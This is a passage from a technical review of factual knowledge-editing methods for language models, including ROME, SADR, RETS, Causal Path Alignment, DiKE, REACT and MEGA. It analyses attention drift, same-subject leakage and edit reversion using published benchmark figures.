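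Same-subject leakage could easily go unnoticed in this overall accuracy. The model had learned roughly 720,000 facts, and only five others were about the edited subject, so it could get all five wrong with no visible effect on the average. The document studies have a similar gap. Slocum and colleagues counted every mention of the claim's topic, whether true or false, and did not test whether the new answer replaced other facts about the same subject.

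## Experiments on attention to the edited subject

ROME changes the vector at the subject, so an edit to "Microsoft" can affect the answer to a question about its headquarters only if attention heads carry the change to the end of the prompt. The heads might attend to "Microsoft" as strongly as before and carry over "Steve Jobs", or the edit might also make them attend more to "Microsoft" and less to the rest of the prompt.

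Wang and colleagues found evidence of this stronger reading, which they call attention drift, in GPT-J edited with ROME. They also designed a way to limit the drift during the edit, which reduced overfitting on every model they tried. On same-subject tests, however, it closed only about a sixth to a third of the gap that ROME creates.

### Copying states from the edited model

To trace the damage, Wang and colleagues ran the edited model on prefixed-fact prompts and stored the outputs of its MLP and attention blocks. They then ran the unedited model on the same prompts and replaced some of its outputs with the stored ones, at one token position and in six consecutive layers at a time. If this makes the right answer less probable, the copied outputs are enough to cause some of the damage in the unedited model.

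The edit lowered the right answer's probability by 5.26 percentage points on average. Copying MLP outputs from around the edited layer lowered it by up to 4.59 points, and copying attention outputs from the middle and upper layers lowered it by up to 3.74. These losses add up to more than the total because they come from two stages of one pathway, in which attention heads pass on the MLP block's output. Results were similar for same-subject prompts.

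This experiment shows a causal effect, but it leaves open whether the heads attend more strongly to the subject. A head's output depends both on how strongly it attends to each token and on the information it takes from that token, and copying the output transfers the effects of both.

### Measuring the drift

Each attention head gives a weight to every token it can attend to, and the weights sum to 1. Wang and colleagues used the KL divergence to compare the last token's weights before and after the edit, then summed the results over all heads in the layers where attention had mattered most. This total correlated with the edit target's probability at 0.62 on the same-subject test and 0.49 on the prefixed-fact test.

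The size of the change at the subject, measured as the distance between the hidden states before and after the edit, was a weaker predictor of the target's probability. The correlation was 0.31 on the same-subject test and 0.01 on the prefixed-fact test.

They also tried narrower measures, to see which tokens and heads matter.

| Change in attention weights, summed over layers | Same-subject | Prefixed-fact |
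|---|---|---|
| To the last subject token, largest among the heads | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| To the last subject token, all heads together | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| To the other tokens, largest among the heads | 0.42 | 0.49 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the main trigger is a few heads attending too strongly to the last subject token. (Their printed formula subtracts the weight after the edit from the weight before it, which would measure a fall, but they describe a rise.) The differences in the table are modest, though. On the same-subject test, the total drift predicts the target's probability better than any of the narrower measures does, so changes at other tokens may matter too.

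A correlation also cannot show that drift causes the wrong answers. An unusually strong edit might increase both the attention to "Microsoft" and the probability of "Steve Jobs" without one causing the other.

### Restoring the original attention weights

The next experiment tests for causation by changing only the attention weights. Wang and colleagues ran the unedited model on the test prompts and stored its attention weights, then ran the edited model on the same prompts with those weights in place of its own. The edited model still had the altered value at the subject, but its heads gave that value only as much weight as the unedited model's heads did.

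Restoring the weights in ten consecutive layers in the middle and upper part of the model had these effects, relative to the edited model:

| Test | Edit target's probability | Right answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Same-subject | −89.6% | +739.2% |
| Prefixed-fact | −54.0% | +28.6% |

The paper's text does not specify which figures belong to which test, but averages elsewhere in the paper show that the 739.2% increase almost certainly does not come from the prefixed-fact test. The right answer on that test has an average probability of about 10% after the edit. An increase of 739.2% would raise it to nearly 88%, whereas the unedited model gives it only 14%.

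The researchers also restored only the last token's attention to one earlier token at a time. Restoring its attention to the last token of the edited subject changed the probabilities about as much as restoring all the attention weights. This is better evidence than the correlations were that attention to the subject is what matters.

The experiment therefore shows that drift causes much of the leakage, at least in GPT-J after ROME edits. It does not show that drift would do harm without the altered value. Putting the edited model's attention weights into the unedited model would test that, but Wang and colleagues do not report such a test. They also do not report how restoring the weights affects the edited fact. If the model also stops naming Steve Jobs as the founder of Microsoft, the intervention removes part of the edit along with the leakage.

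### Why the search increases attention

ROME's search can make "Steve Jobs" more probable by changing the information that attention heads take from the vector at "Microsoft", but it can also change the vector so that the heads give it more weight. To separate these effects, Wang and colleagues made 100 ROME edits to GPT-2 XL while blocking gradients through the attention weights. The weights could still change as a side effect, but the search no longer had a gradient to guide those changes.

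In about half of the edits, the target's probability still rose above 95%, but in many of the others it stayed very low. The table compares ordinary ROME with the blocked version for these easier and harder edits.

| Score | Easier edits, ROME → blocked | Harder edits, ROME → blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Edit success | 100.0 → 100.0 | 98.4 → 71.4 |
| Paraphrase | 100.0 → 91.0 | 90.9 → 77.2 |
| Prefixed-fact | 16.0 → 40.3 | 9.0 → 37.7 |

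The unedited model scored about 55% on the prefixed-fact test. Much of the drift seems to have been unnecessary for the easier edits, since they succeeded without it and interfered much less with other facts. The harder edits depended more on drift, and ordinary ROME also produced more drift on facts that were harder to install without it (correlation 0.748).

Cao and colleagues also found that the middle and late attention layers contribute most of the shift towards the new answer, with fine-tuning and in-context editing as well as with ROME and MEMIT. A large contribution from attention is therefore not in itself a sign of overfitting. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) report a surge in these contributions after ROME and MEMIT edits to GPT-2 XL and Llama-3.2, and argue that the surge is how the edits succeed, not a side effect.

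### Selective Attention Drift Restriction

Wang and colleagues' remedy, Selective Attention Drift Restriction (SADR), adds a penalty for drift to the search for v*. The search now minimises L(z) + γ · L_SADR(z), where L(z) is ROME's usual loss, γ sets the weight of the penalty, and

L_SADR(z) = averageⱼ Σ_l Σ_{h ∈ H_l} KL( W_{l,h}(xⱼ + p) ‖ W^z_{l,h}(xⱼ + p) )

Here p, xⱼ and z mean the same as in ROME's loss. W_{l,h} is the set of attention weights from the prompt's last token to all the tokens in layer l and head h of the unedited model. W^z_{l,h} is the same set with z in place.

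The penalty applies only to the heads in H_l. A head belongs to this set if, with z in place, it attends to the last subject token more strongly than any head in the same layer did before the edit.

Suppose that, in one layer of the unedited model, the highest attention weight any head gives "Microsoft" is 0.4. If the trial vector raises another head's weight from 0.3 to 0.6, that head exceeds the 0.4 limit, and the penalty pulls all its weights back towards their original values. A head that goes from 0.1 to 0.35 is not penalized, even though its attention to "Microsoft" has more than tripled. The set of penalized heads changes during the search, because a head that falls below the limit drops out of it.

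Wang and colleagues compared this rule with a penalty on every head, using ROME on GPT-J. The selective rule scored slightly higher on both edit success and specificity (the average of the same-relation, same-subject and prefixed-fact scores) at every penalty weight they tried. They conclude that only excessive attention needs correcting. This makes sense because a penalty on every head counteracts the changes that make the edit work as well as those that cause the leak.

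SADR does not change the rank-one formula and, unlike the data augmentation that Zhang and colleagues tested, needs no extra facts about the subject. It may need a longer search, and Wang and colleagues raised ROME's limit from 20 steps to 80. In their timing test on GPT-J, SADR increased the time per edit from 7.8 to 9.65 seconds.

### How much the restriction helps

The table shows scores for ROME without and with SADR, in percent, with the unedited model's score in brackets.

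| Model | Same-subject | Prefixed-fact | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama (1.1B) | 19.28 → 29.87 (85.66) | 47.05 → 50.51 (56.03) | 91.24 → 89.81 |
| GPT-J (6B) | 11.94 → 27.75 (79.73) | 30.42 → 49.35 (61.99) | 99.58 → 96.36 |
| Llama-3 (8B) | 29.38 → 47.67 (92.66) | 52.21 → 58.51 (64.25) | 99.52 → 96.90 |
| Llama-2 (13B) | 34.89 → 56.29 (94.92) | 55.67 → 59.47 (62.59) | 97.14 → 94.16 |
| GPT-NeoX (20B) | 15.11 → 34.89 (83.76) | 8.84 → 34.95 (58.34) | 98.75 → 96.13 |

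Success on the edit prompt itself hardly changed. On GPT-J it went from 99.88% to 99.76%, and on Llama-3 from 99.88% to 99.82%.

SADR recovered 39% to 60% of the performance lost to the edit on the prefixed-fact test, but only 16% to 36% on the same-subject test. With SADR, GPT-J still ranked the edit target above the true answer on more than 70% of same-subject questions, and Llama-3 did so on about half.

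SADR also helped with MEMIT and PMET on all five models. The largest gain on the same-subject test was for MEMIT on Llama-2-13B, where the score rose from 15.89% to 48.23%, and the smallest was for PMET on GPT-J, where it rose from 27.68% to 33.33%.

The average probabilities show a similar gap. On same-subject questions, SADR raised GPT-J's average probability for the true answer from 3.29% to 5.85%, compared with 8.83% before the edit. On Llama-3, SADR raised it from 6.95% to 10.50%, still far below the 26.99% before the edit.

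Nine annotators compared texts from edited GPT-J and Llama-3 models with and without SADR. When judging specificity after ROME edits, they preferred the SADR text in 28% of comparisons and the plain ROME text in 18%, and called the rest ties. The prompts for these texts contained the edited subject and relation, so the comparison gives little evidence of how the models answer other questions about the subject.

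### The cost in edit strength

The paraphrase scores understate how much SADR weakens the edit, because the edit target can lose a lot of probability and still be more probable than the old answer. On GPT-J, the paraphrase score fell by about three points, but the average probability of the edit target on paraphrases fell from 76.93% to 53.73%. On Llama-3, that probability fell from 64.06% to 47.03%.

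As with LTI, SADR's gains might come simply from a weaker edit, which there are easier ways to get. Wang and colleagues therefore compared SADR with ordinary tuning of ROME on 500 edits to GPT-J. They varied the number of search steps (from 7 to 120), the learning rate, and the weight of the essence-drift penalty. For each setting, they plotted the right answer's probability on the specificity tests against the edit target's average probability on the edit prompt and its paraphrases.

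On both the same-subject and the prefixed-fact test, SADR left the right answer more probable than any of the ordinary adjustments did at a similar edit strength. These adjustments included varying the number of search steps, and stopping after 7 steps is a simple way to weaken an edit, so SADR's gains are not just the result of weaker edits. The comparison does not include LTI, so it is unclear whether SADR or LTI loses less edit strength for the same reduction in leakage.

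### Other editors and datasets

Wang and colleagues also added an attention penalty to WISE and MEND, two editors outside the locate-then-edit family. They applied it while training WISE's side memory and MEND's second network, and reported results for GPT-J.

| Score | WISE, without → with | MEND, without → with | Unedited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same-subject | 25.24 → 36.44 | 24.46 → 39.73 | 79.73 |
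| Same-relation | 67.12 → 71.22 | 11.80 → 11.90 | 82.43 |
| Prefixed-fact | 5.87 → 12.73 | 5.40 → 7.38 | 61.99 |
| Paraphrase | 38.60 → 35.40 | 92.30 → 92.80 | 17.70 |

Drift evidently contributes to same-subject leakage in these editors as well. But the penalty barely improved MEND's same-relation score, as expected, because same-relation questions don't mention the edited subject, so limiting attention to it cannot help. MEND's same-relation score was also far lower here than the roughly 53% in EVOKE and CounterFact_RS, which suggests that Wang and colleagues used a different configuration or a much stronger edit.

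SADR's gains with ROME on GPT-J persisted on larger sets of edits. On all 21,919 CounterFact edits, SADR raised the prefixed-fact score from 29.44% to 48.62%, compared with 62.74% for the unedited model. On the mixture of question-and-answer data and recent Wikipedia facts, it raised the same-subject score from 18.81% to 34.59%, about half the unedited model's 68.19%. Wang and colleagues tested SADR only on one edit at a time, not on batches or long series of edits.

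### Why much of the leakage remains

A stronger penalty would probably not close the gap. When Wang and colleagues increased γ from 0.005 to 0.08 on a sample of 500 edits, the same-subject score rose only from 33.83% to 34.13%. They present this as a sign that SADR is easy to tune. It also suggests that the method reaches its limit early, perhaps because the penalty does not apply to heads whose attention stays within their layer's original maximum.

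SADR also restrains attention only on the edit prompt. On another prompt, such as "Microsoft is headquartered in", other heads may respond to the altered vector, and the search does not test for this. Wang and colleagues restored the original attention weights on the test prompts themselves and for every head, which may be why that experiment reduced the target's probability so much.

Some leakage remained even in that experiment. On same-subject questions, GPT-J edited with ROME gives the edit target an average probability of 48.4%, and a reduction of 89.6% would leave about 5%. The unedited model gives the true answer an average probability of only 8.83%, so the target could still be more probable than the true answer on many questions.

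The rest of the problem may lie in the altered value. Wang and colleagues suggest that an edit can erase or obscure other knowledge about the subject. *Disentangling Knowledge Representations for Large Language Model Editing* (2025) suggests that this happens because the vector for a subject encodes many attributes in an entangled form, so changing one can disturb the others. If the new value no longer contains a clear signal for "Redmond", a head that attends to "Microsoft" as strongly as before will still fail to retrieve it.

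## Making the edit depend on the relation

ROME writes a new fact at the last subject token, before the model has processed the relation. SADR limits how strongly later attention heads attend to the altered vector, but the vector is still altered for every question about the subject. Other editing methods make the edit depend on the relation. RETS writes the new fact at the last token of the relation, while Causal Path Alignment and DiKE use the relation to choose a better value for the subject. REACT and MEGA leave the weights unchanged and determine for each prompt whether to apply the edit.

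Most of these methods make the edit target much less likely on same-subject tests, but they do much less to restore the correct answer. They are also still uncommon, and in November 2026 *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* listed relation-aware editing as future work.

### Where the model gathers the relation

In *Relation Also Knows*, Liu and colleagues traced the relation much as Meng and colleagues had traced the subject. They added noise to the relation's words in 1,000 facts, then restored the output of one MLP or attention block at a time. In GPT-2 XL, restoring an output at the last relation token raised the right answer's probability by 2.23 percentage points on average, compared with at most 0.06 points at any other position. GPT-J showed the same pattern, but in Llama-2-7B the effect at the last relation token was only 0.06 points.

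This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the last relation token is also the last token of each prompt. The model predicts the answer at that position, so restoring an output there affects the answer most directly.

In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues examined what the model stores at the last relation token. They translated the vector there into vocabulary words and counted how many of the top 50 were possible answers for the relation. For "Evan Dimas Darmono is a native speaker of", the top words in GPT-2 XL included "color" and "flu" at layer 15, but "Arabic", "Sanskrit" and "Hindi" at layer 35. The share of possible answers rose until about layer 36 of 48 and then levelled off. Switching off MLP blocks at this token lowered the share much more than switching off attention did.

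Attention may still matter. *Assessing Knowledge Editing in Language Models via Relation Perspective* (2023) had already traced relational knowledge to attention layers as well as MLP blocks, and suggested that editing methods perform poorly on relations because they change only the MLP blocks.

### Writing the edit at the last relation token

Liu and colleagues built an editor, RETS, that changes one MLP block at the last relation token, in layer 36 of GPT-2 XL or layer 18 of GPT-J. It searches for a value the same way ROME does. In "Microsoft was founded by", the key now comes from "by", so it can contain information about both Microsoft and founding.

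The drawback is that this key contains too little information about Microsoft. At the last relation token, keys for prompts with the same relation but different subjects had an average cosine similarity of 0.54. An edit there would therefore also change the answer to "Amazon was founded by". To limit this, RETS adds a constraint to ROME's formula:

Ŵ = W + Λ((C + KᵣKᵣᵀ)⁻¹k*)ᵀ

Kᵣ holds the keys at the last relation token for 20,000 CounterFact prompts about many subjects. Adding KᵣKᵣᵀ to C reduces the change along the directions of these keys. Λ has the same formula as in ROME, but with C + KᵣKᵣᵀ in place of C.

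The table shows the results on CounterFact_RS. All scores except fluency are percentages. Fluency drops when the generated text becomes repetitive.

| Model and editor | Same-subject | Same-relation | Paraphrase | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 41.1 | 76.0 | 96.4 | 622.6 |
| GPT-2 XL, RETS | 78.5 | 68.6 | 71.5 | 577.4 |
| GPT-2 XL, RETS without constraint | 86.9 | 35.1 | 67.2 | 626.1 |
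| GPT-J, ROME | 48.5 | 79.4 | 99.0 | 620.5 |
| GPT-J, RETS | 83.3 | 65.5 | 74.2 | 542.4 |
| GPT-J, RETS without constraint | 90.7 | 23.7 | 82.0 | 618.1 |

Without the constraint, RETS mostly preserves the subject's other facts but spreads the new answer to other subjects, which is the opposite of ROME's weakness. The constraint prevents much of this spread. However, the prompts it protects come from the same dataset as the test questions, so it might help less on other data.

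The keys also explain the loss on paraphrases. A paraphrase keeps the subject, so ROME's key hardly changes. At the last relation token, however, keys for paraphrases had an average similarity of only 0.39, lower than keys for prompts about different subjects. An edit at this position is therefore more likely to affect a prompt about another subject than a paraphrase of the edited prompt.

Liu and colleagues attribute the drop in fluency to the constraint, and the scores without it support that explanation. They tested RETS only on single edits. *BetaEdit* found that writing at the end of the prompt works poorly over a long series of edits.

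### The subject-dominant shortcut

The same group's later method keeps the edit at the subject but changes how the search finds the value. In *Causal Path Alignment*, Liu and colleagues argue that the ordinary search settles on a "subject-dominant shortcut", which they define as:

P(o* | s, r) ≈ P(o* | s)

In words, once the subject is in the prompt, the relation barely changes the edit target's probability. "Steve Jobs" would be about as likely after "Microsoft is headquartered in" as after "Microsoft was founded by".

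Their evidence is that the search has strong gradients at both the subject and the relation, yet the edited model comes to depend mainly on the subject. In Qwen2.5-7B, the gradients stayed strong at both positions until the search ended, so the search could have used the relation throughout. In one example, which edited Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue, the largest effect of restoring an MLP output rose from about 0.2 to about 0.8 at the subject but hardly rose at the relation.

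This supports a shift towards the subject, but edited models do not always reach the extreme that the definition describes. ROME's search aims for a target probability of about 95% on the edit prompt. On EVOKE's same-subject questions, the target's average probability after a ROME edit was 54% in GPT-J and 22% in Llama-2-7B, so the relation still made a difference, especially in Llama-2-7B.

### Causal Path Alignment

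Causal Path Alignment (CPA) replaces the search for v* with two shorter searches. In GPT-J, the first runs the prompt "Microsoft was founded by" and replaces the vector at "by" in layer 11 with a trial vector h. It adjusts h to minimise:

L₁(h) = averageⱼ [ −log P_h(o* | xⱼ + p) ] + λ · KL( P_h ‖ P )

The first term makes "Steve Jobs" more probable, and the second limits how far the model's predictions move from their original values. The result, h*, is a state at the end of the relation that leads to the new answer without changing the vector at "Microsoft".

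The second search works at the subject. It places a trial value v in the MLP output at "Microsoft" in layer 6 and minimises:

L₂(v) = ‖ F(v, p) − h* ‖

F(v, p) is the vector the model computes at "by" in layer 11 when v is in place. The search therefore looks for a value that makes the model produce h* by itself. ROME then writes this value into the weights with its rank-one formula.

The second loss does not include "Steve Jobs", so it gives no direct advantage to a value that favours his name under every relation. But it does not include any other relation, so it can protect "Redmond" only indirectly, if a value that produces h* after "was founded by" has a different effect after "is headquartered in".

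Liu and colleagues derive the two losses from the joint probability of the answer and the relation state, given the subject's value:

log P(o*, h | v) = log P(o* | h, v) + log P(h | v)

CPA then replaces P(o* | h, v) with P(o* | h), which assumes that the subject's value affects the answer only through h. In the actual model, attention heads above layer 11 can still read "Microsoft" directly, so CPA encourages the answer to depend on the relation but does not guarantee it.

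An ablation on 2,000 edits shows why the method needs both searches. With only the first search, same-relation scores fell to about 20–35%, similar to those of RETS without its constraint. With ROME's ordinary search at the subject, the same-subject score was about 46%. Full CPA scored 83.4% on same-relation questions and 84.5% on same-subject questions in Qwen2.5-14B. When Liu and colleagues repeated the causal tracing after CPA edits, the increases at the subject and the relation were also closer in size.

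### How CPA compares with other editors

Liu and colleagues compared CPA with five other editors. The table shows same-subject scores on CounterFact_RS, in percent. CPA and LTI both use ROME to write the edit. LTI trains the edited model to imitate an unedited model that has the new fact in its prompt.

| Editor | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 45.7 | 52.8 | 70.7 | 56.9 |
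| MEMIT | 61.5 | 66.8 | 64.7 | 66.7 |
| AlphaEdit | 41.2 | 60.4 | 65.0 | – |
| RETS | 78.7 | 81.5 | 52.9 | 83.2 |
| ROME with LTI | 57.2 | 82.5 | 84.6 | 78.1 |
| ROME with CPA | 72.2 | 83.5 | 92.2 | 84.5 |

CPA improves on ROME by between 21.5 and 30.7 points. It beats the other remedies less consistently. On GPT-J it is only one point ahead of LTI, and on GPT-2 XL it is behind RETS. But RETS does badly on Qwen2.5-7B, where it also scores only 42.7% on same-relation questions, compared with 84.0% for CPA. CPA keeps fluency close to ROME's on all four models.

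The gain on Qwen2.5-7B came with a small loss of edit success, from 99.8% with ROME to 96.2%. When Liu and colleagues added CPA to other editors on that model, success fell by more. AlphaEdit's same-subject score rose from 65.0% to 88.9%, while its success rate fell from 100% to 92.0%. MEMIT's same-subject score rose from 64.7% to 90.6%, and its success rate fell from 100% to 93.8%.

The main comparison omits paraphrase scores, where RETS lost the most. Two other experiments suggest that CPA also lowers these scores. On 1,500 question-and-answer edits from ZsRE, CPA's success rate on GPT-J was 87.1%, compared with 99.9% for ROME, and its paraphrase score was 71.0%, compared with 94.2%. Liu and colleagues suggest that the subject is less central in questions than in statements, which makes it harder for CPA to find a stable relation state.

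They also varied the layer of the relation state in GPT-J, using 200 prompts. Layers that gave better same-subject scores gave worse paraphrase scores. They think a state in a late layer is too closely tied to the exact words of the prompt. Some of CPA's protection may therefore come from the edit applying to fewer phrasings.

CPA takes about 20 seconds per edit on Qwen2.5-7B, compared with about 15 for ROME and 19 for LTI, and uses no more memory than ROME.

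### Suppressing the target without restoring the answer

CounterFact_RS compares the edit target with the model's original answer, so it cannot show whether that answer has regained its probability. EVOKE records both probabilities. Liu and colleagues do not say which EVOKE task they used, but their ROME scores closely match Zhang and colleagues' scores on the same-subject test. On GPT-J, for example, the target's average probability was 53.1% in one paper and 54.15% in the other.

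Each cell in the table gives the average probability of the edit target (DP), the average probability of the right answer (CAP), and the share of questions on which the right answer is more probable than the edit target (EOS). The scores for the unedited models come from Zhang and colleagues' same-subject test.

| Editor | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 / 4.9 / 85.6 | 0.6 / 7.0 / 80.4 | – | – |
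| ROME | 39.1 / 2.8 / 21.6 | 53.1 / 1.9 / 6.1 | 16.6 / 9.3 / 42.6 | 18.1 / 9.4 / 45.3 |
| MEMIT | 38.0 / 1.9 / 10.9 | 38.8 / 2.2 / 12.3 | 12.2 / 11.3 / 52.6 | 16.9 / 15.3 / 48.9 |
| AlphaEdit | 34.5 / 2.1 / 15.5 | 38.2 / 2.5 / 14.8 | 20.8 / 8.0 / 33.6 | – |
| RETS | 5.2 / 4.8 / 61.4 | 30.1 / 4.2 / 30.7 | 10.2 / 14.1 / 70.5 | 33.8 / 7.9 / 29.0 |
| ROME with LTI | 17.7 / 3.6 / 31.4 | 9.0 / 3.5 / 32.5 | 4.5 / 6.6 / 52.8 | 16.4 / 11.6 / 59.8 |
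| ROME with CPA | 5.7 / 2.5 / 36.5 | 7.8 / 3.1 / 37.3 | 0.8 / 8.5 / 76.2 | 6.9 / 12.7 / 62.8 |

CPA makes the edit target much less probable but barely raises the probability of the right answer. On GPT-J, the target's probability is 45 percentage points lower with CPA than with plain ROME. The right answer's probability is only about one point higher, and is still less than half its original level. Almost all of the probability taken from the target goes to other continuations.

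On GPT-2 XL and Qwen2.5-7B, the right answer is slightly less probable with CPA than with plain ROME. The EOS on Qwen2.5-7B still rises from 42.6% to 76.2%, because it only requires the right answer to be more probable than the edit target. A model could therefore score much better without becoming more likely to say that Microsoft has its headquarters in Redmond.

RETS does better on this measure in three of the four models. On GPT-2 XL, the right answer's average probability after the edit is 4.8%, almost the same as before. RETS does not change the vector at the subject, so this fits the idea that editors such as ROME overwrite some of the subject's other attributes. On Qwen2.5-14B, however, RETS has the lowest probability for the right answer and the highest for the target, so moving the edit is not a dependable remedy.

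### The learning rate as a simpler remedy

Lowering the learning rate used to search for v* might also provide some of CPA's advantage. Most locate-then-edit methods, including CPA, use a rate of 0.5, a value inherited from ROME and MEMIT. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* reports that such large steps make the subject's vector extremely long. A cap then shortens the vector, but its length remains outside the model's normal range.

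With this setting, MEMIT also leaks on newer models. On EVOKE's same-subject questions, it made the edit target more probable than the right answer in 73% of cases on Llama-3.1-8B, 70% on Mistral-7B and 75% on Qwen3.5-9B. In the unedited models, the target was more probable in only 2% to 6% of cases.

Lowering the rate to 0.01 brought the vectors back into the normal range. On Llama-3.1-8B, MEMIT with only this change did better on every measure than MEMIT with LTI at the old rate. Liu and colleagues compared CPA with other methods run at those methods' published settings, so their comparison cannot show how much CPA would add to a ROME search with smaller steps.

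### Separating the relevant part of the subject's vector

DiKE, the editor introduced in *Disentangling Knowledge Representations for Large Language Model Editing*, tries to preserve the subject's other facts directly. It trains a small network to split the subject's vector into a part related to the edited fact and a part that is unrelated. The network takes both the subject's vector hₛ and the relation's vector hᵣ as input:

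related part = f(W₁hₛ + W₂hᵣ)

unrelated part = f(W₃hₛ + W₄hᵣ)

Here f is a simple nonlinear function. During training, the network has to produce parts that can replace the original vector. The model should still name Microsoft's founder when given the related part, and still answer questions about the company's other attributes when given the unrelated part. A second network has to rebuild the original vector from the two parts.

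To make an edit, DiKE searches for a change to the related part only, then rebuilds the subject's vector. It writes the result with a modified form of MEMIT's update Δ:

Ŵ = W + (W₃ᵀW₃ + I)⁻¹Δ

The factor in front of Δ shrinks the change along directions that W₃ uses to extract the unrelated part. The key still comes from the subject, so the value is the same for every relation. DiKE relies on that value leaving the unrelated part unchanged.

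The same paper introduced FINE-KED, a set of same-subject tests. The table shows how well each editor preserved the subject's other facts, in percent.

| Model | Unedited | ROME | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | DiKE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 65.8 | 49.5 | 49.6 | 46.4 | 55.0 |
| GPT-J | 87.6 | 50.3 | 59.7 | 57.2 | 71.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 80.9 | 53.0 | 61.5 | 65.6 | 70.6 |

DiKE recovered about a third of ROME's loss on GPT-2 XL and more than half on the other two models. It was especially useful when the two relations were similar, such as a country's head of state and its capital. On these questions, GPT-J scored 44.9% with ROME and 74.1% with DiKE.

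It also kept most of the edit's strength, losing much less than RETS did. Edits succeeded in at least 97% of cases on FINE-KED, and the paraphrase score on CounterFact was 96.1% for GPT-J, compared with 99.7% for ROME.

Part of the benefit probably comes from training on other facts about each subject, which also helped in Zhang and colleagues' data augmentation trial. When the researchers gave MEMIT several of the subject's other facts to preserve during each edit, its score on GPT-J rose from 59.7% to 65.9%. DiKE does better, and it doesn't need such facts for every new edit because its network learns the separation once. Only 1.39% of the subjects in the FINE-KED edits had appeared in its training data.

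### Deciding when to apply the change

An editor can also leave the weights unchanged and change the model's internal vectors only on relevant prompts. If a gate could detect questions about who founded Microsoft, the model would answer all other questions as it did before. *REACT* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combines such a gate with a vector that represents the new fact.

To find this vector, they generate 512 pairs of sentences that differ only in the old and new answers. For an edit that credits Google instead of Apple with creating the Apple A5 chip, one sentence in a pair might praise Apple's dedication to innovation and the other Google's. REACT summarises the model's internal vectors for these sentences and learns to convert them into a "belief shift" r for each layer. It then changes a vector h as follows:

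h′ = h + α · sign(hᵀr) · r, if the gate is open

h′ = h, if the gate is closed

The learned number α sets the size of the change. The gate compares the model's vectors for the plain prompt with those for the same prompt preceded by an instruction to accept the new fact. It opens if a trained classifier finds them similar enough.

On CounterFact with Llama-3.1-8B, 95.6% of REACT's edits succeeded, compared with 99.8% for MEMIT, and its paraphrase score was 82.2%, compared with MEMIT's 52.3%. REACT left all the unrelated answers there unchanged. The table shows the same-subject results on EVOKE, again as DP / CAP / EOS. GRACE, another editor in the comparison, stores edits outside the weights and retrieves them for inputs close to the original prompt.

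| Editor | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 60.3 / 25.3 / 21.4 | 42.7 / 23.3 / 30.1 |
| GRACE | 13.4 / 56.1 / 93.0 | 13.5 / 37.0 / 79.3 |
| REACT | 0 / 30.0 / 98.2 | 0 / 26.1 / 88.6 |

REACT almost solves the overfitting problem on Llama-3.1-8B, as measured by EOS. But it gives the right answer a far lower probability (CAP) than GRACE does, and only a slightly higher one than MEMIT does. Zhong and colleagues describe the moderate CAP scores as deliberate caution that avoids overconfident updates.

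GRACE's results suggest a less favourable explanation. Its paraphrase score was only about 1%, so it rarely applied an edit beyond the original prompt, and its other scores should be close to those of the unedited model. If REACT's gate had stayed closed on same-subject questions, its scores would have resembled GRACE's. Instead, the target's probability fell to zero and the right answer's fell by nearly half on Llama-3.1-8B. The gate probably opened on many of these questions, and the change then suppressed both answers. Zhong and colleagues give no scores for the unedited models, which would show whether this explanation is correct.

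REACT also takes a lot of compute to prepare. Training took 52 GPU-hours for each model, and the version for Llama-3.1-8B has about a billion parameters of its own.

MEGA, Cao and colleagues' editor from *The Anatomy of an Edit*, also works on internal vectors. It builds on their finding that middle and late attention layers promote a new answer most. For each edit, MEGA collects vectors from prompts that lead to the old and the new answer and learns a linear map from one set to the other. It applies this map after attention in a range of middle and late layers, but only if the prompt is close enough to the edit's own prompts.

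On 120 CounterFact edits, MEGA succeeded in 99% of cases on both GPT-2 XL and Llama-2-7B. Its paraphrase scores were 93% and 91%, compared with 80% and 81% for ROME. But on the 120 RippleEdits edits, MEGA preserved only 32% of the subject's other facts on GPT-2 XL, where ROME preserved 27%, and only 33% on Llama-2-7B, where ROME preserved 53%. MEGA's edits also succeeded less often on RippleEdits, in about 80% of cases, compared with at least 96% for ROME.

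The gate may be part of the reason, because it measures the distance between whole prompts, and a question about Prince's mother is probably close to one about his sibling. For RippleEdits, Cao and colleagues also prepared each edit with prompts about its logical consequences, which may have made the gate open for a wider range of prompts.

They also tried applying the map to MLP outputs instead. On GPT-2 XL, one such version preserved 71% of the subject's other facts, but only 2% of its edits succeeded.

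## Why the same edit can leak and also revert

An edit that changes Microsoft's founder to Steve Jobs can leak, putting "Steve Jobs" into answers about Microsoft's headquarters. The same edit can also revert, meaning that the model returns to its old answer, when a few words come before the question. For example, the model may name Bill Gates again if the question follows "Is Bill Gates the founder of Microsoft?" These seem to be opposite problems, since leakage suggests that the edit is too strong and reversion suggests that it is too weak.

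Researchers have traced both leaking and reverting to the last subject token and to attention heads in later layers. The two failures may have a common cause, or they may be separate faults that involve the same parts of the model. No study seems to have measured both on the same edits, so the evidence for a common cause is indirect.

### Prompts that bring back the old answer

Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, call an edit superficial if the model gives the new answer to the plain prompt but returns to the old one when certain text precedes the prompt. They tried three kinds of prefix: a Wikipedia summary of the old answer, the old answer repeated several times, and a question containing the old fact, such as "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?"

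The table shows how often Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave the old answer after CounterFact edits, in percent.

| Editor | Wikipedia summary | Repeated answer | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| FT | 49.5 | 30.7 | 29.1 |
| MEND | 35.2 | 34.5 | 33.7 |
| ROME | 55.0 | 61.7 | 38.4 |
| MEMIT | 52.8 | 40.2 | 37.2 |
| PMET | 70.3 | 66.7 | 39.3 |
| AlphaEdit | 72.5 | 68.2 | 34.5 |

Xie and colleagues kept only test cases in which a ROME, MEMIT or MEND edit had already reverted, so these figures do not show how common reversion is. They did not use AlphaEdit or PMET to select cases, yet edits made with these two methods reverted more often than the other editors' edits with the first two prefixes. The same prompts therefore cause quite different edits to revert.

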